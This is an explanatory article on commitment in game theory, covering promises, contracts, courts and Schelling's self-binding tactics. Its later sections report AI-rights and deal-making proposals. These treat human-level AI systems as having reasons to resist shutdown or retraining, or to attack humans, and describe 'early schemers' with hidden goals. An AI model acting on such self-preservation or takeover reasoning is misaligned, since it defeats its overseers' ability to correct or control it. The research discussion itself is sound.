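# Pre-commitment between agents: contracts, disclosed source code and self-binding

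## Why a promise alone may not produce cooperation

A commitment, or pre-commitment, is a step an agent takes in advance to restrict its own later choices or change their consequences. Examples include a shopkeeper signing a lease with a penalty for leaving early and a general burning the boats his army would need for a retreat. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study commitment largely because, without it, two agents who would both gain from cooperating often fail to do so, since neither can trust what the other will do later. In a sale, for example, whichever side pays or ships first risks getting nothing in return.

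Agents can fail to cooperate even when they are well informed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on building AI systems that cooperate, distinguishes failures caused by missing or mistaken information from "commitment problems", in which an agent cannot make a credible threat or promise. A threat or promise is credible when others have reason to expect that the agent will carry it out. Some scholars hold that rational agents fail to cooperate only when they face one of these two problems. Two small games show commitment problems that arise without missing or mistaken information.

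### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about a prosecutor who tempts two arrested accomplices to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also presents the game as a trade. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each must choose whether to hand their cap over (cooperate) or keep it (defect), without seeing the other's choice. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

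| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it up. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it up. Defecting, or keeping his cap, strictly dominates cooperating because Bill gets more from it whatever Rose does. He doesn't need to predict her choice or know what the caps are worth to her. Rose is in the same position, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both gave them up.

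Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches alone from defection to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does.

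| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates, because a driver does better to dare if the other swerves (5 rather than 3) and to swerve if the other dares (1 rather than -9). So there are two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the one in which they dare, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur.

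In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. A driver will do this only if daring and swerving yield the same on average, since otherwise the driver would choose the better one. Let p be the probability that the other driver dares. Daring then yields -9p + 5(1 - p), or 5 - 14p, and swerving yields p + 3(1 - p), or 3 - 2p. The two are equal when p = 1/6. Each driver therefore dares one time in six and expects 3 - 2/6, or 8/3. Both dare, and crash, with probability 1/36. This is the only equilibrium in which both drivers behave alike, and it is worse for both than an agreement to swerve, which would give them 3 each. But that agreement would not hold by itself, because a driver who expected the other to keep it would gain 2 by daring.

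### What an announcement can do

Suppose the players may talk first, and Rose says she will hand over her cap. Her announcement is cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the term for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. They argue that a statement about one's own plans is still highly credible if it is both self-signaling and self-committing. It is self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true, and self-committing when the listener's belief gives the speaker an incentive to do as she said. In their example, two colleagues want to eat dinner together and do not much mind where. When one says which restaurant she is going to, she has no reason to lie, and if her colleague believes her, she has good reason to go there.

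Rose's announcement has neither property. She wants Bill to give up his cap whatever she means to do with hers, so she would say the same thing if she were lying. If he believed her and gave up his cap, she would get 3 by breaking her promise and 2 by keeping it. Trust alone would not solve the problem, because Bill does better by keeping his own cap even if he believes her completely.

In Chicken, a driver might announce "I will dare". This is self-committing, because a listener who believes it will swerve, which makes daring the speaker's best choice. It is not self-signaling, because a driver who secretly means to swerve would also like the other to believe it, and so get 3 instead of 1. Farrell and Rabin discuss another case in which a message is self-committing but not self-signaling, which they take from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7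 each if both hunt rabbits, while a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each wants the other to hunt stag, whatever she plans to do herself, so Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing. Farrell and Rabin think this argument has some force but suspect that talk would do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt stag.

Chicken is harder than the stag hunt because both drivers can announce that they will go straight, which leaves unsettled who will swerve. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analysed a related conflict among firms considering entering a market with room for only one. Talk sometimes helped the firms coordinate, but it could not make them coordinate completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

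Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and that people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes behave as though each wants to cooperate if the other does. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment that compared messages with information about what a partner had done in the previous round. Messages were more effective than this information in games where they are credible in theory, and less effective where they are not, as Farrell and Rabin's analysis would lead one to expect. Yet the subjects took messages into account in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument that a bare promise achieves nothing therefore applies to agents who care only about the payoffs in the table.

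### Threats and promises that nobody would want to carry out

Most threats and promises concern what the speaker will do after the listener has acted, so the order of moves matters. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection, which became the standard test for such cases. A set of strategies passes if it is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and of every subgame. A subgame is what remains of the game from some point onward, even a point the players do not expect to reach. If the game is finite and everyone sees every move, one can find the strategies that pass by working backward from the last move.

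Suppose the drivers in Chicken move one after the other, and the second driver announces that he will dare no matter what. If the first driver believes him, she swerves and gets 1 instead of -9, and he then dares and gets 5. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But if she dares anyway, he gets 1 by swerving and -9 by daring, so he swerves. His threat is not credible because he would not want to carry it out, and she can work this out beforehand. She therefore dares, and the only subgame-perfect outcome gives her 5 and him 1.

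The cap exchange fails in a similar way. Rose acts first, and Bill promises to hand over his cap once he has hers. But at that point he would get 3 from keeping both caps and only 2 from handing his over, so he would keep both. Rose foresees this and keeps her own. An empty threat can survive in a Nash equilibrium because a successful threat never has to be carried out. Bill would have to carry out his promise if it succeeded, so it fails even the weaker test of Nash equilibrium.

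Repeating the exchange can help, because Bill then has future exchanges to lose. It does not help players of this kind if both know which round is the last. In the last round, neither has future exchanges to lose, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

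### The hitchhiker

The best-known version of this problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers a great reward for a lift home, but he can pay only once they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying. He knows he would not pay, and the driver can tell, so the driver leaves without him.

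Deciding to keep the promise would get the stranded driver home, but Parfit argues that he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. If he could make that decision, he would not be someone who never acts against his own interest.

In the 1984 text the traveller loses only a night. Later versions made the stakes mortal and the payment small. The wiki entry *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* quotes one in which the traveller is running out of water and the driver, an expert at reading faces, wants $100 on reaching town. The essay *Precommitments* puts the price at $1,000. In this form the inability to commit costs the traveller everything, although both parties want the deal and neither is mistaken about anything. The traveller would gladly give up the freedom to break the promise, and has no means of doing so. Better acting would help only with a driver who took selfish strangers at their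 word. A traveller with a settled disposition to keep promises, by contrast, gets the lift, pays, and lives. (Whether it is rational to pay once safely in town is something on which decision theories disagree.)

### What commitment changes

In Chicken, a player can win by making an unconditional commitment to dare that the other player sees before choosing. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, the sort of tactic the economist Thomas Schelling made famous, can no longer swerve, whether or not they are willing to crash. The other driver's best reply is to swerve, which gives the committed driver 5 and the other 1, compared with an expected 8/3 each in the random equilibrium. The commitment prevents a crash by settling who gives way. It has to come first, because if both drivers have thrown out their wheels, both get -9.

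The same kind of commitment backfires in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Rose binds herself to hand over her cap whatever happens, Bill keeps his and gets 3, while Rose gets 0, which is less than she would have had without the commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of many AI systems interacting, notes that others can exploit an inflexible commitment to cooperate. One of its examples is the "Endless Shrimp" offer from the restaurant chain Red Lobster, which some people have blamed for the chain's bankruptcy. The survey adds that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent who uses it with care, and Rose could have chosen not to commit.

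Rose needs a conditional commitment, one whose content depends on what the other agent does or has committed to. Suppose she binds herself to hand over her cap if and only if Bill hands over his. Bill can no longer get 3. He gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* uses this argument to show that a single conditional commitment is enough to solve the dilemma. The argument assumes that Rose's move can depend on Bill's actual move, either because she sees what he does before she acts or because a device acts for her, such as a computer program that can read the program acting for Bill.

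The other remedy is to change the payoffs. Each player puts down a deposit worth more than 1 and loses it by defecting. Cooperation is then the dominant choice, because defecting yields less than the 2 from cooperating with a cooperator and less than the 0 from cooperating with a defector. Both players have to put down the deposit. If only Rose does, she cooperates, Bill keeps his cap, and she gets 0 again.

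### Kinds of commitment, and when to check them

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls a commitment device "soft" if it changes incentives but leaves every option open, as the deposit does, and "hard" if it removes an option, as burning the boats does. Commitments also differ in who must take part. An agent can make a one-sided commitment alone, but a joint commitment, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent.

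One-sided unconditional commitments are probably the easiest to make, since they often require only a step that is hard to reverse. One-sided conditional commitments are harder to construct because they bind an agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour, and most of the conditional commitments found in society may be joint ones. Several one-sided conditional commitments can also together amount to a joint one. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits to give its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

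*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that the agent will follow through. A swindler can also be believed, so it matters what the others can check, and when. They can verify a commitment ex ante, by checking before the act that it will hold, or ex post, by finding out afterwards whether the agent kept it. The driver who reads the hitchhiker's face verifies ex ante. A driver who could only wait to see whether the money appeared would verify ex post, after giving the lift. Finding out then is useful only if somebody can act on the answer, for instance by suing the hitchhiker or warning other drivers. Contracts can rely on ex post verification because a court imposes its penalty after the breach. The discarded steering wheel requires ex ante verification because the other driver has to see it before choosing.

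Four main things can make a commitment credible. The first is an outside enforcer, such as a court. *Precommitments* quotes Schelling's remark that the right to be sued is "the power to make a promise", because nobody lends to a person they cannot hold to the debt. The second is a visible act of self-binding, which needs no court but works only if the other side is watching. The third is a disposition to keep promises that others can detect, at least roughly. The philosopher David Gauthier called people translucent, meaning that others can read their intentions better than by guessing but without certainty. The fourth is source code that the other side can read before it acts. Each has known weaknesses, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists some of them. Contracts leave cases out and cost money to enforce, while a program may be impossible to inspect in full, or its owner may alter it after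 the inspection.

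## Contracts and courts: cooperation backed by an outside enforcer

Bill's promise to hand over his cap once he has Rose's fails because he would be better off keeping both caps. A court can change this by making him worse off if he breaks the promise than if he keeps it. He then has a reason to keep it, and Rose, who can foresee this, has a reason to go first.

The best-known defence of this remedy is in the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagined two people who live under no government and agree that each will later do something for the other. Whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because nothing assures them that the other will follow. Hobbes thought words were too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger, and wrote in a later chapter that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Any reasonable suspicion therefore voids the agreement.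 A power strong enough to compel both parties removes the grounds for suspicion, so whoever agreed to go first must do so.

Hobbes considered other reasons why people might keep their word. Some take pride in not needing to break it, but he thought such people too rare to rely on, especially among those who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. Others fear the god by whom they have sworn. He concluded that fear of other people is usually the strongest motive, but that it holds people to their promises only where some power is clearly stronger than they are.

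On this view the threat of punishment helps the person it threatens. Schelling (1956) makes this point in *An Essay on Bargaining* with the remark about the right to be sued. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, and both would be better off if the promise held, but no court will enforce it.

### Fines and damages

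Suppose a court fines convicted defectors an amount f, a defector is detected and convicted with probability p, and the players care only about their average payoff. If the other player cooperates, Bill gets 3 - pf by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, he gets 1 - pf by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperating is better in both cases when pf exceeds 1. Hobbes stated nearly the same condition when he called for a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". The fine must exceed 2 if the court punishes half of all defectors, and 10 if it punishes one in ten.

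A large fine can therefore make up for poor detection, but only as far as the defector can pay. Schelling mentions a contractor with no assets, in a country that does not imprison debtors, who may lose the contract because a court could take nothing from him. If Bill owns property worth w and the court can only seize it, p must exceed 1/w.

In a contract case the court usually orders the party in breach to pay damages to the victim. The ordinary measure is expectation damages, which put the victim in the position that performance would have produced. Rose expected 2 and got 0, so Bill owes her 2. If the court always enforces this, lawsuits cost nothing and the two claims cancel when both players defect, the cap exchange becomes:

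| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Bill defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Bill now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Rose does. He can also safely go first, since damages will cover his loss if she then defects.

Enforcement has to make a defector more likely than not to pay. If a defector must pay the victim 2 with probability p, defecting on a cooperator yields 3 - 2p on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation only if p exceeds 1/2. Cooperating with a defector yields 2p, which beats the 1 from mutual defection under the same condition. A fine of 2 would deter breach at the same threshold, but it would leave the victim with nothing.

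Lawsuits also cost money. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, include this cost in a model of an ordinary sale. Buyer and seller get 3 each if both perform. Without a contract, a party who cheats gets 5 and the victim gets 0. With a contract, a one-sided breach leaves each with 2, because the cheater loses 3, of which 2 goes to the victim and 1 to litigation. Both parties still prefer to perform, so in equilibrium nobody sues or pays for litigation.

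### When breach pays

Damages do not always prevent breach, and some economists think they should not. Suppose that after Bill and Rose have signed, a collector offers a high price for the pair of caps, so that keeping both is now worth 5 to Bill instead of 3. He breaks the contract, pays Rose 2 in damages and keeps 3, instead of the 2 he would have had from performing. Rose is as well off as she would have been if Bill had performed, and together they have 5 instead of 4. Lawyers and economists call this efficient breach.

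A fine of more than 3 that was sure to be imposed would have stopped Bill. But the caps could still have reached the collector if Rose had agreed to release Bill. Hobbes noted that forgiveness frees a person from a covenant as fully as performance does. If Bill paid her 2.5 to agree, each would end up with 2.5. So the choice between heavy penalties and damages partly decides who gets the extra value. Bill keeps all of it under damages but has to share it with Rose under a heavy penalty.

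The argument for efficient breach assumes that the court measures the loss correctly. Suppose the temptation is 3, as it was originally, but the court values Rose's loss at only 0.5, perhaps because she liked the blue cap for reasons she can't prove. Bill then gets 2.5 by breaching and Rose gets 0.5, for a total of 3 instead of 4. The argument also assumes that enforcement is reliable. With a temptation of 5, Bill does better by breaching whatever the value of p, since 5 - 2p is never below 3. But Rose receives 2p on average, so she is fully compensated only if Bill is certain to pay.

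The power to release also makes contracts better suited to promises than to threats. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. If the bet is enforceable and the seller knows of it, the seller seems to have no choice but to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A promise does not have this weakness, because the person who could release the promisor is the one who wants the promise kept.

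### Paying the other side to cooperate

A contract can reward cooperation as well as punish defection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player could make a legally binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie modeled such offers in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005). In their model, the players simultaneously announce payments that depend on what everyone does, and then play the game. They showed that the outcome can still be inefficient, even when the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write.

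A small change to the cap exchange shows why. Suppose the temptation is 3.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. If each player offers the other slightly more than 1.5 for cooperating, cooperation is the best choice for both. The payments cancel and each ends up with 2. But Rose can do better by replacing her offer. She promises Bill a ruinous sum if she hands over her own cap, which guarantees that she will keep it. She then offers him slightly more than 1 for his. Bill can get only 1 by keeping his cap, so he sells, and Rose ends up with just under 2.5.

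Bill could do the same to her. No pair of offers can satisfy both, since each can secure almost 2.5 and there is at most 4 to share. (With the original temptation of 3, Rose would get just under 2 from the manoeuvre, so mutual cooperation survives, but only barely.)

The manoeuvre works because Rose can change her side of the arrangement while Bill remains bound to his. A contract that binds neither player until both have signed prevents this. Suppose it imposes a penalty of 2 on any defector. If both sign, they get 2 each, and if either refuses, they get 1 each. The contract solves their commitment problem but leaves them with a bargaining problem, because either may hold out for better terms before signing.

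### What contracts leave out

Courts can punish only breaches that they can recognise. Schelling gives the example of a voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot. The buyer can't see how the voter voted, so payment may have to depend on whether the candidate won. Similarly, employers pay salesmen a commission on sales because they cannot measure skill and effort. In both cases, the parties contract on something they can observe, even though it differs somewhat from what they care about.

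The parties may also be unable to foresee what they will need. Suppose a parts maker spends 4 on a mould that fits only one carmaker's design. The parts will be worth 6 to the carmaker, so the investment would create a gain of 2. If the two firms cannot fix the design and price in advance, they bargain after the mould exists. By then the 4 is spent and the mould has no other use. If they split the 6 equally, the parts maker gets 3 and loses 1 overall. It foresees this, so it doesn't make the mould. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Nobody has broken a contract, so a court has nothing to punish.

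Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) is a standard analysis. In their model, a buyer and a seller invest before they know what the goods will be worth or cost, and can revise the contract once they find out. A court can see whether they traded, but not which of them refused if they didn't. Hart and Moore found that under these conditions the parties generally invest too little. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt replied in 1995 that if a court can verify whether the seller delivered, a contract giving the seller the option to deliver at a set price can restore efficient investment.

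Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, apply the idea of incomplete contracts to AI agents. They consider a world that may be in any of several states, which they write as ω. The highest total payoff the players could achieve in a state is W*(ω). A contract cannot always respond to the exact state, because its terms may lump together states that call for different actions. For a contract M, let W(M, ω) be the total payoff in the best Nash equilibrium available to self-interested players. The "cooperation gap" is the average shortfall:

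Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) - W(M, ω)]

Their theorem concerns "strictly incontractible" contracts, under which there is a positive probability of a state where none of the best combinations of actions is a Nash equilibrium. If every available contract has this property, then Δ(M) is greater than 0 for all of them. A corollary strengthens this result by showing that a single positive lower bound on Δ(M) holds for all these contracts, so Δ(M) cannot shrink toward zero as contracts improve.

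The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption. Even the best equilibrium falls short of the ideal in the troublesome states and can at most match it in the others, so the average falls short too. The theorem's practical relevance depends on whether the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when a contract can cover every relevant circumstance or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, though they regard fully contractible settings as unrealistic. The theorem therefore does not establish how much real contracts lose, or that a particular contract loses anything.

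Their remedy is to build agents that maximise their own payoff plus λ times the sum of everyone's payoffs. In the cap exchange, any λ above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. They tested the idea on language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the contract could enforce the choice to cooperate but not the level of effort. With enforced contracts, models told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time but scored only about 40% on efficiency, because they shirked. Models told to maximise the group's total scored close to 100% with or without a contract. This second result is less informative, because those models were told to do roughly that.

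Courts will not enforce some promises, even when the terms are clear enough to assess. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals people might make before AI transforms the economy, points out that common law courts generally do not let people sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist. Two people who wanted to insure each other against an uncertain windfall might therefore have to rely on private means. They could use escrow, in which a neutral party holds assets until the outcome is known, but only for wealth they already have.

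### Who binds the enforcer?

A power strong enough to enforce everyone else's promises may be able to break its own. Hobbes accepted this, arguing that the sovereign was never subject to the laws because he makes them and can repeal inconvenient ones, and "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". If Hobbes is right, a ruler has the same trouble borrowing money as anyone else who cannot be sued.

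Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England found a way around this in the late seventeenth century. The Stuart kings had taken forced loans and repaid them late or not at all, and lenders had little recourse. After the Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also just replaced one king, so its threat to replace another was credible. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast argued that people were willing to lend because the Crown could no longer cheat them.

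Economic historians dispute how much of the growth in borrowing the new constitution explains. But the argument suggests, in answer to Hobbes, that a ruler who cannot bind himself may still be bound if the power to make, fund and interpret the law is divided among several parties, each with an interest in checking the others. The outermost layer of enforcement then depends on what Parliament, the judges and the Crown each expect the others to do, rather than on another court.

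### Order without state courts

Much ordinary business depends less on courts than Hobbes's argument would suggest. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, most of them in Wisconsin. He found that firms often left important terms vague and seldom sued over a broken agreement. They usually negotiated, often without mentioning the contract, because they wanted to go on doing business and protect their reputations. But these firms worked in a country with functioning courts, so Macaulay's evidence does not show how they would have behaved if they could not sue.

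Medieval merchants are a harder case because they traded with strangers from places beyond the reach of any one state. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled how private judges could have supported this trade. In their model, each trader meets a new partner every time, so victims cannot punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again. But before trading, a trader can pay a judge to find out whether his partner has ignored an earlier judgment. Only traders who have inquired can complain to the judge if their partner cheats them. The judge cannot seize anything, but he records any trader who refuses to pay damages, and later partners who inquire will not trade honestly with that trader.

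The punishment in this model is the loss of future trade, so honest dealing is an equilibrium only if traders value the future enough and the judge's fees are low enough. The judge must also refrain from taking bribes or demanding money for a clean record. The hope of future fees can give the judge a reason to be honest, but the problem of how to bind the enforcer recurs here on a smaller scale.

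Salib and Goldstein discuss the view, from Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991), that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes through informal norms and reputation. They reply that this works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that formal law matters more as trade becomes complex and impersonal. In the private judge model, reputation can also support some trade between strangers, because the judge lets them act on reputations they could not have learned themselves.

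Two parties who would otherwise deal only once can also create future dealings by dividing one large exchange into many small ones. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being the only one to give. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep going. Strict backward reasoning from a known last round still undermines cooperation, as it does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but a person who doubts that the other will follow that reasoning to the end can test this by risking one small contribution.

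Great powers have no court above them, and the largest bargains between them may be hard to divide. Forethought considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows which of them AI might enable to dominate the other. In its example, without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each side values resources by their logarithm, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000, so both would sign, but whichever side later came out ahead would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

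The essay suggests making the two sides grow in step, so that each can retaliate if the other pulls ahead. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single defection is decisive, and both are patient. A key technology developed in secret could violate the first two conditions. Alternatively, the two powers could jointly build an armed enforcer controlled by AI systems designed to uphold the treaty. A human world police force strong enough to enforce the treaty would be worth capturing. The essay argues that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be hard to tamper with and easy to verify. That would solve the capture problem, but only if verification worked far better than it does today.

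### Contracts with parties the law does not recognise

To rely on a court, a party must be able to sue over promises made to it. To make promises a court can enforce, it must be possible to sue the party, and the party must have something to lose. Companies can do both without being human, but AI systems can do neither because the law treats them as property. Hobbes thought people could not make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept a transfer of rights. That reason would not exclude an AI system that can read and negotiate a contract.

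Salib and Goldstein argue that giving advanced AI systems such rights would make people safer. They mean systems roughly as capable as humans, with goals that differ from their owners'. The owners will want to shut such a system down or retrain it, and the system will have an incentive to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

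On this account, legal duties would not help much, because a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to fear from a fine. A simple right not to be deleted makes AIs better off at the expense of humans, who therefore have a reason to withdraw it later. The right is also fragile because it depends on the payoffs. Suppose humans may still put AIs to work for human ends but must leave them enough to make obedience worthwhile. The AIs must get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. There is enough for both if a lone attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999.

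The two sides also could not sign a contract not to fight, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it, and perhaps nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary contracts, in which an AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. An AI would gain little from such contracts if its owner could seize whatever it earned, so Salib and Goldstein add the rights to hold property and to bring basic claims in tort, the law of wrongful injury. Property also makes an AI's own promises enforceable, since a court can take the property if the AI breaks them.

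The case for peace rests on the long-run value of this trade. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade forever. After 1,667 exchanges, a party that has kept trading has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving later gains less weight) and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each exchange counts δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 - δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Frequent trade could meet this condition because little time would pass between exchanges, but a party that expected to be able to win everything next year might not be patient enough.

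Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with the gains from trade included, because a party that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help here too, by signalling that humans understand the gains from trade and intend to pursue them. They acknowledge that the incentives would fail if an AI could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, or if humans had nothing left to offer it. They would also make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous.

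Hobbes's problem about the sovereign is especially serious for this proposal, because humans would write the laws, staff the courts and be able to repeal the rights. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans would keep the rights because trade is worth more than confiscation. If so, the courts make each bargain credible, but only while both sides expect to gain from the court system.

### Promises made through people who can sue

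Legislatures may not grant such rights soon, and some people want to make deals with AI systems before they do. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed paying AI systems to be safe and useful when those systems may have hidden goals of their own but cannot yet seize power. They treated the credibility of human promises as a bottleneck. An AI has little reason to give up an opportunity now in exchange for a later payment that nobody is obliged to make.

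Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) tries to get around the AI's lack of standing, and credits its central idea to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The AI company makes a separate contract with each of several people, who agree to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company. In return, the company agrees to pay each person if the AIs behave as specified and would spend the money acceptably. The recommendation gives the company something in exchange for its promise, which helps make the contract binding.

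Each of these people also promises the AIs that they will spend the money as the AIs ask. If the company fails to pay, the person can sue, and promises to spend any settlement in the same way. The AIs would choose people they trusted, ideally in several countries. They would need to trust the courts only to enforce an ordinary contract between a company and a person. They would not have to trust the company, or believe that a human court would side with a machine against its makers.

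No court, however, would enforce the last promise, from the person to the AI. Spreading the money among several people reduces the risk of losing everything but does not increase the share that the AI can expect. If each of five people is 80% likely to keep the promise, independently of the others, the chance that all five break it is about 1 in 3,000, but the AI still loses a fifth of the money on average. In the discussion of the proposal, one participant conceded that most of its credibility would come from the habits of "particular people" rather than from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

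The other main objection is that the AI may have no way to tell whether the contracts exist. A company that controls everything the AI reads could forge documents and messages from the people it trusts. This would defeat all five promises, however honest the five people were. Nardo had no solution for a system under such tight control. An AI that could browse the internet and speak to people by video would be harder to deceive, so it could more easily believe the company's promise, but it would also be harder to supervise, which would make its own compliance harder to check.

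## Binding oneself first in the game of Chicken

Some conflicts have no court to settle them, and in Chicken neither driver would sign a contract that made them the one to swerve. But a driver can change the game alone by giving up the ability to swerve. Schelling built a theory of bargaining around such acts, first in *An Essay on Bargaining* and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprinted the essay. He argued that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

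In his example, a house buyer would pay up to $20,000. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $16,000 and both know these limits. At any price in between, each would concede a little more rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other. The limits alone don't determine a price, so the buyer can gain by visibly losing the freedom to pay more than $16,000.

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he came up with the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years working on foreign aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. The idea also changed game theory. Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) that Selten, who devised the test of subgame perfection, and his co-author John Harsanyi credited Schelling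 with first showing how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

### What each tactic takes away

Burning a bridge removes an action altogether. Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, describes how the Greek commander Xenophon, expecting an attack, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine, so the enemy could no longer hope that they would run. Schelling thought the small American garrison in West Berlin worked similarly. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but they had no graceful way to withdraw, and their deaths would have drawn the United States into the war. He conceded that nobody can be sure what kept the Soviet Union from attacking western Europe.

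A public pledge leaves the option of backing down open but attaches a penalty to it. Before a wage negotiation, union officials may persuade their members that the company can easily pay $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less. The officials would then risk their own jobs by accepting $1.60. In Chicken, a driver facing someone who dares gets 1 by swerving and -9 by crashing, so a pledge to dare binds the driver fully only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 10. The audience must also be able to learn what the speaker demanded and what the speaker finally accepted. Schelling adds that a pledge needs a natural stopping place. A refusal to go below $2.07½ is hard to believe unless the figure follows from a principle such as matching the cost of living.

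A delegate with fixed instructions lacks the authority to concede. An agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months cannot be talked into paying $17,000. Some governments have given their soldiers similar instructions. A Swiss order of 1940 told every soldier that the country would fight if attacked, and that any order to the contrary was enemy propaganda. *The Art of Commitment* suggests that the order was meant mainly for discipline and morale, but an invader who knew of it would have had less reason to expect threats against the Swiss government to end the resistance.

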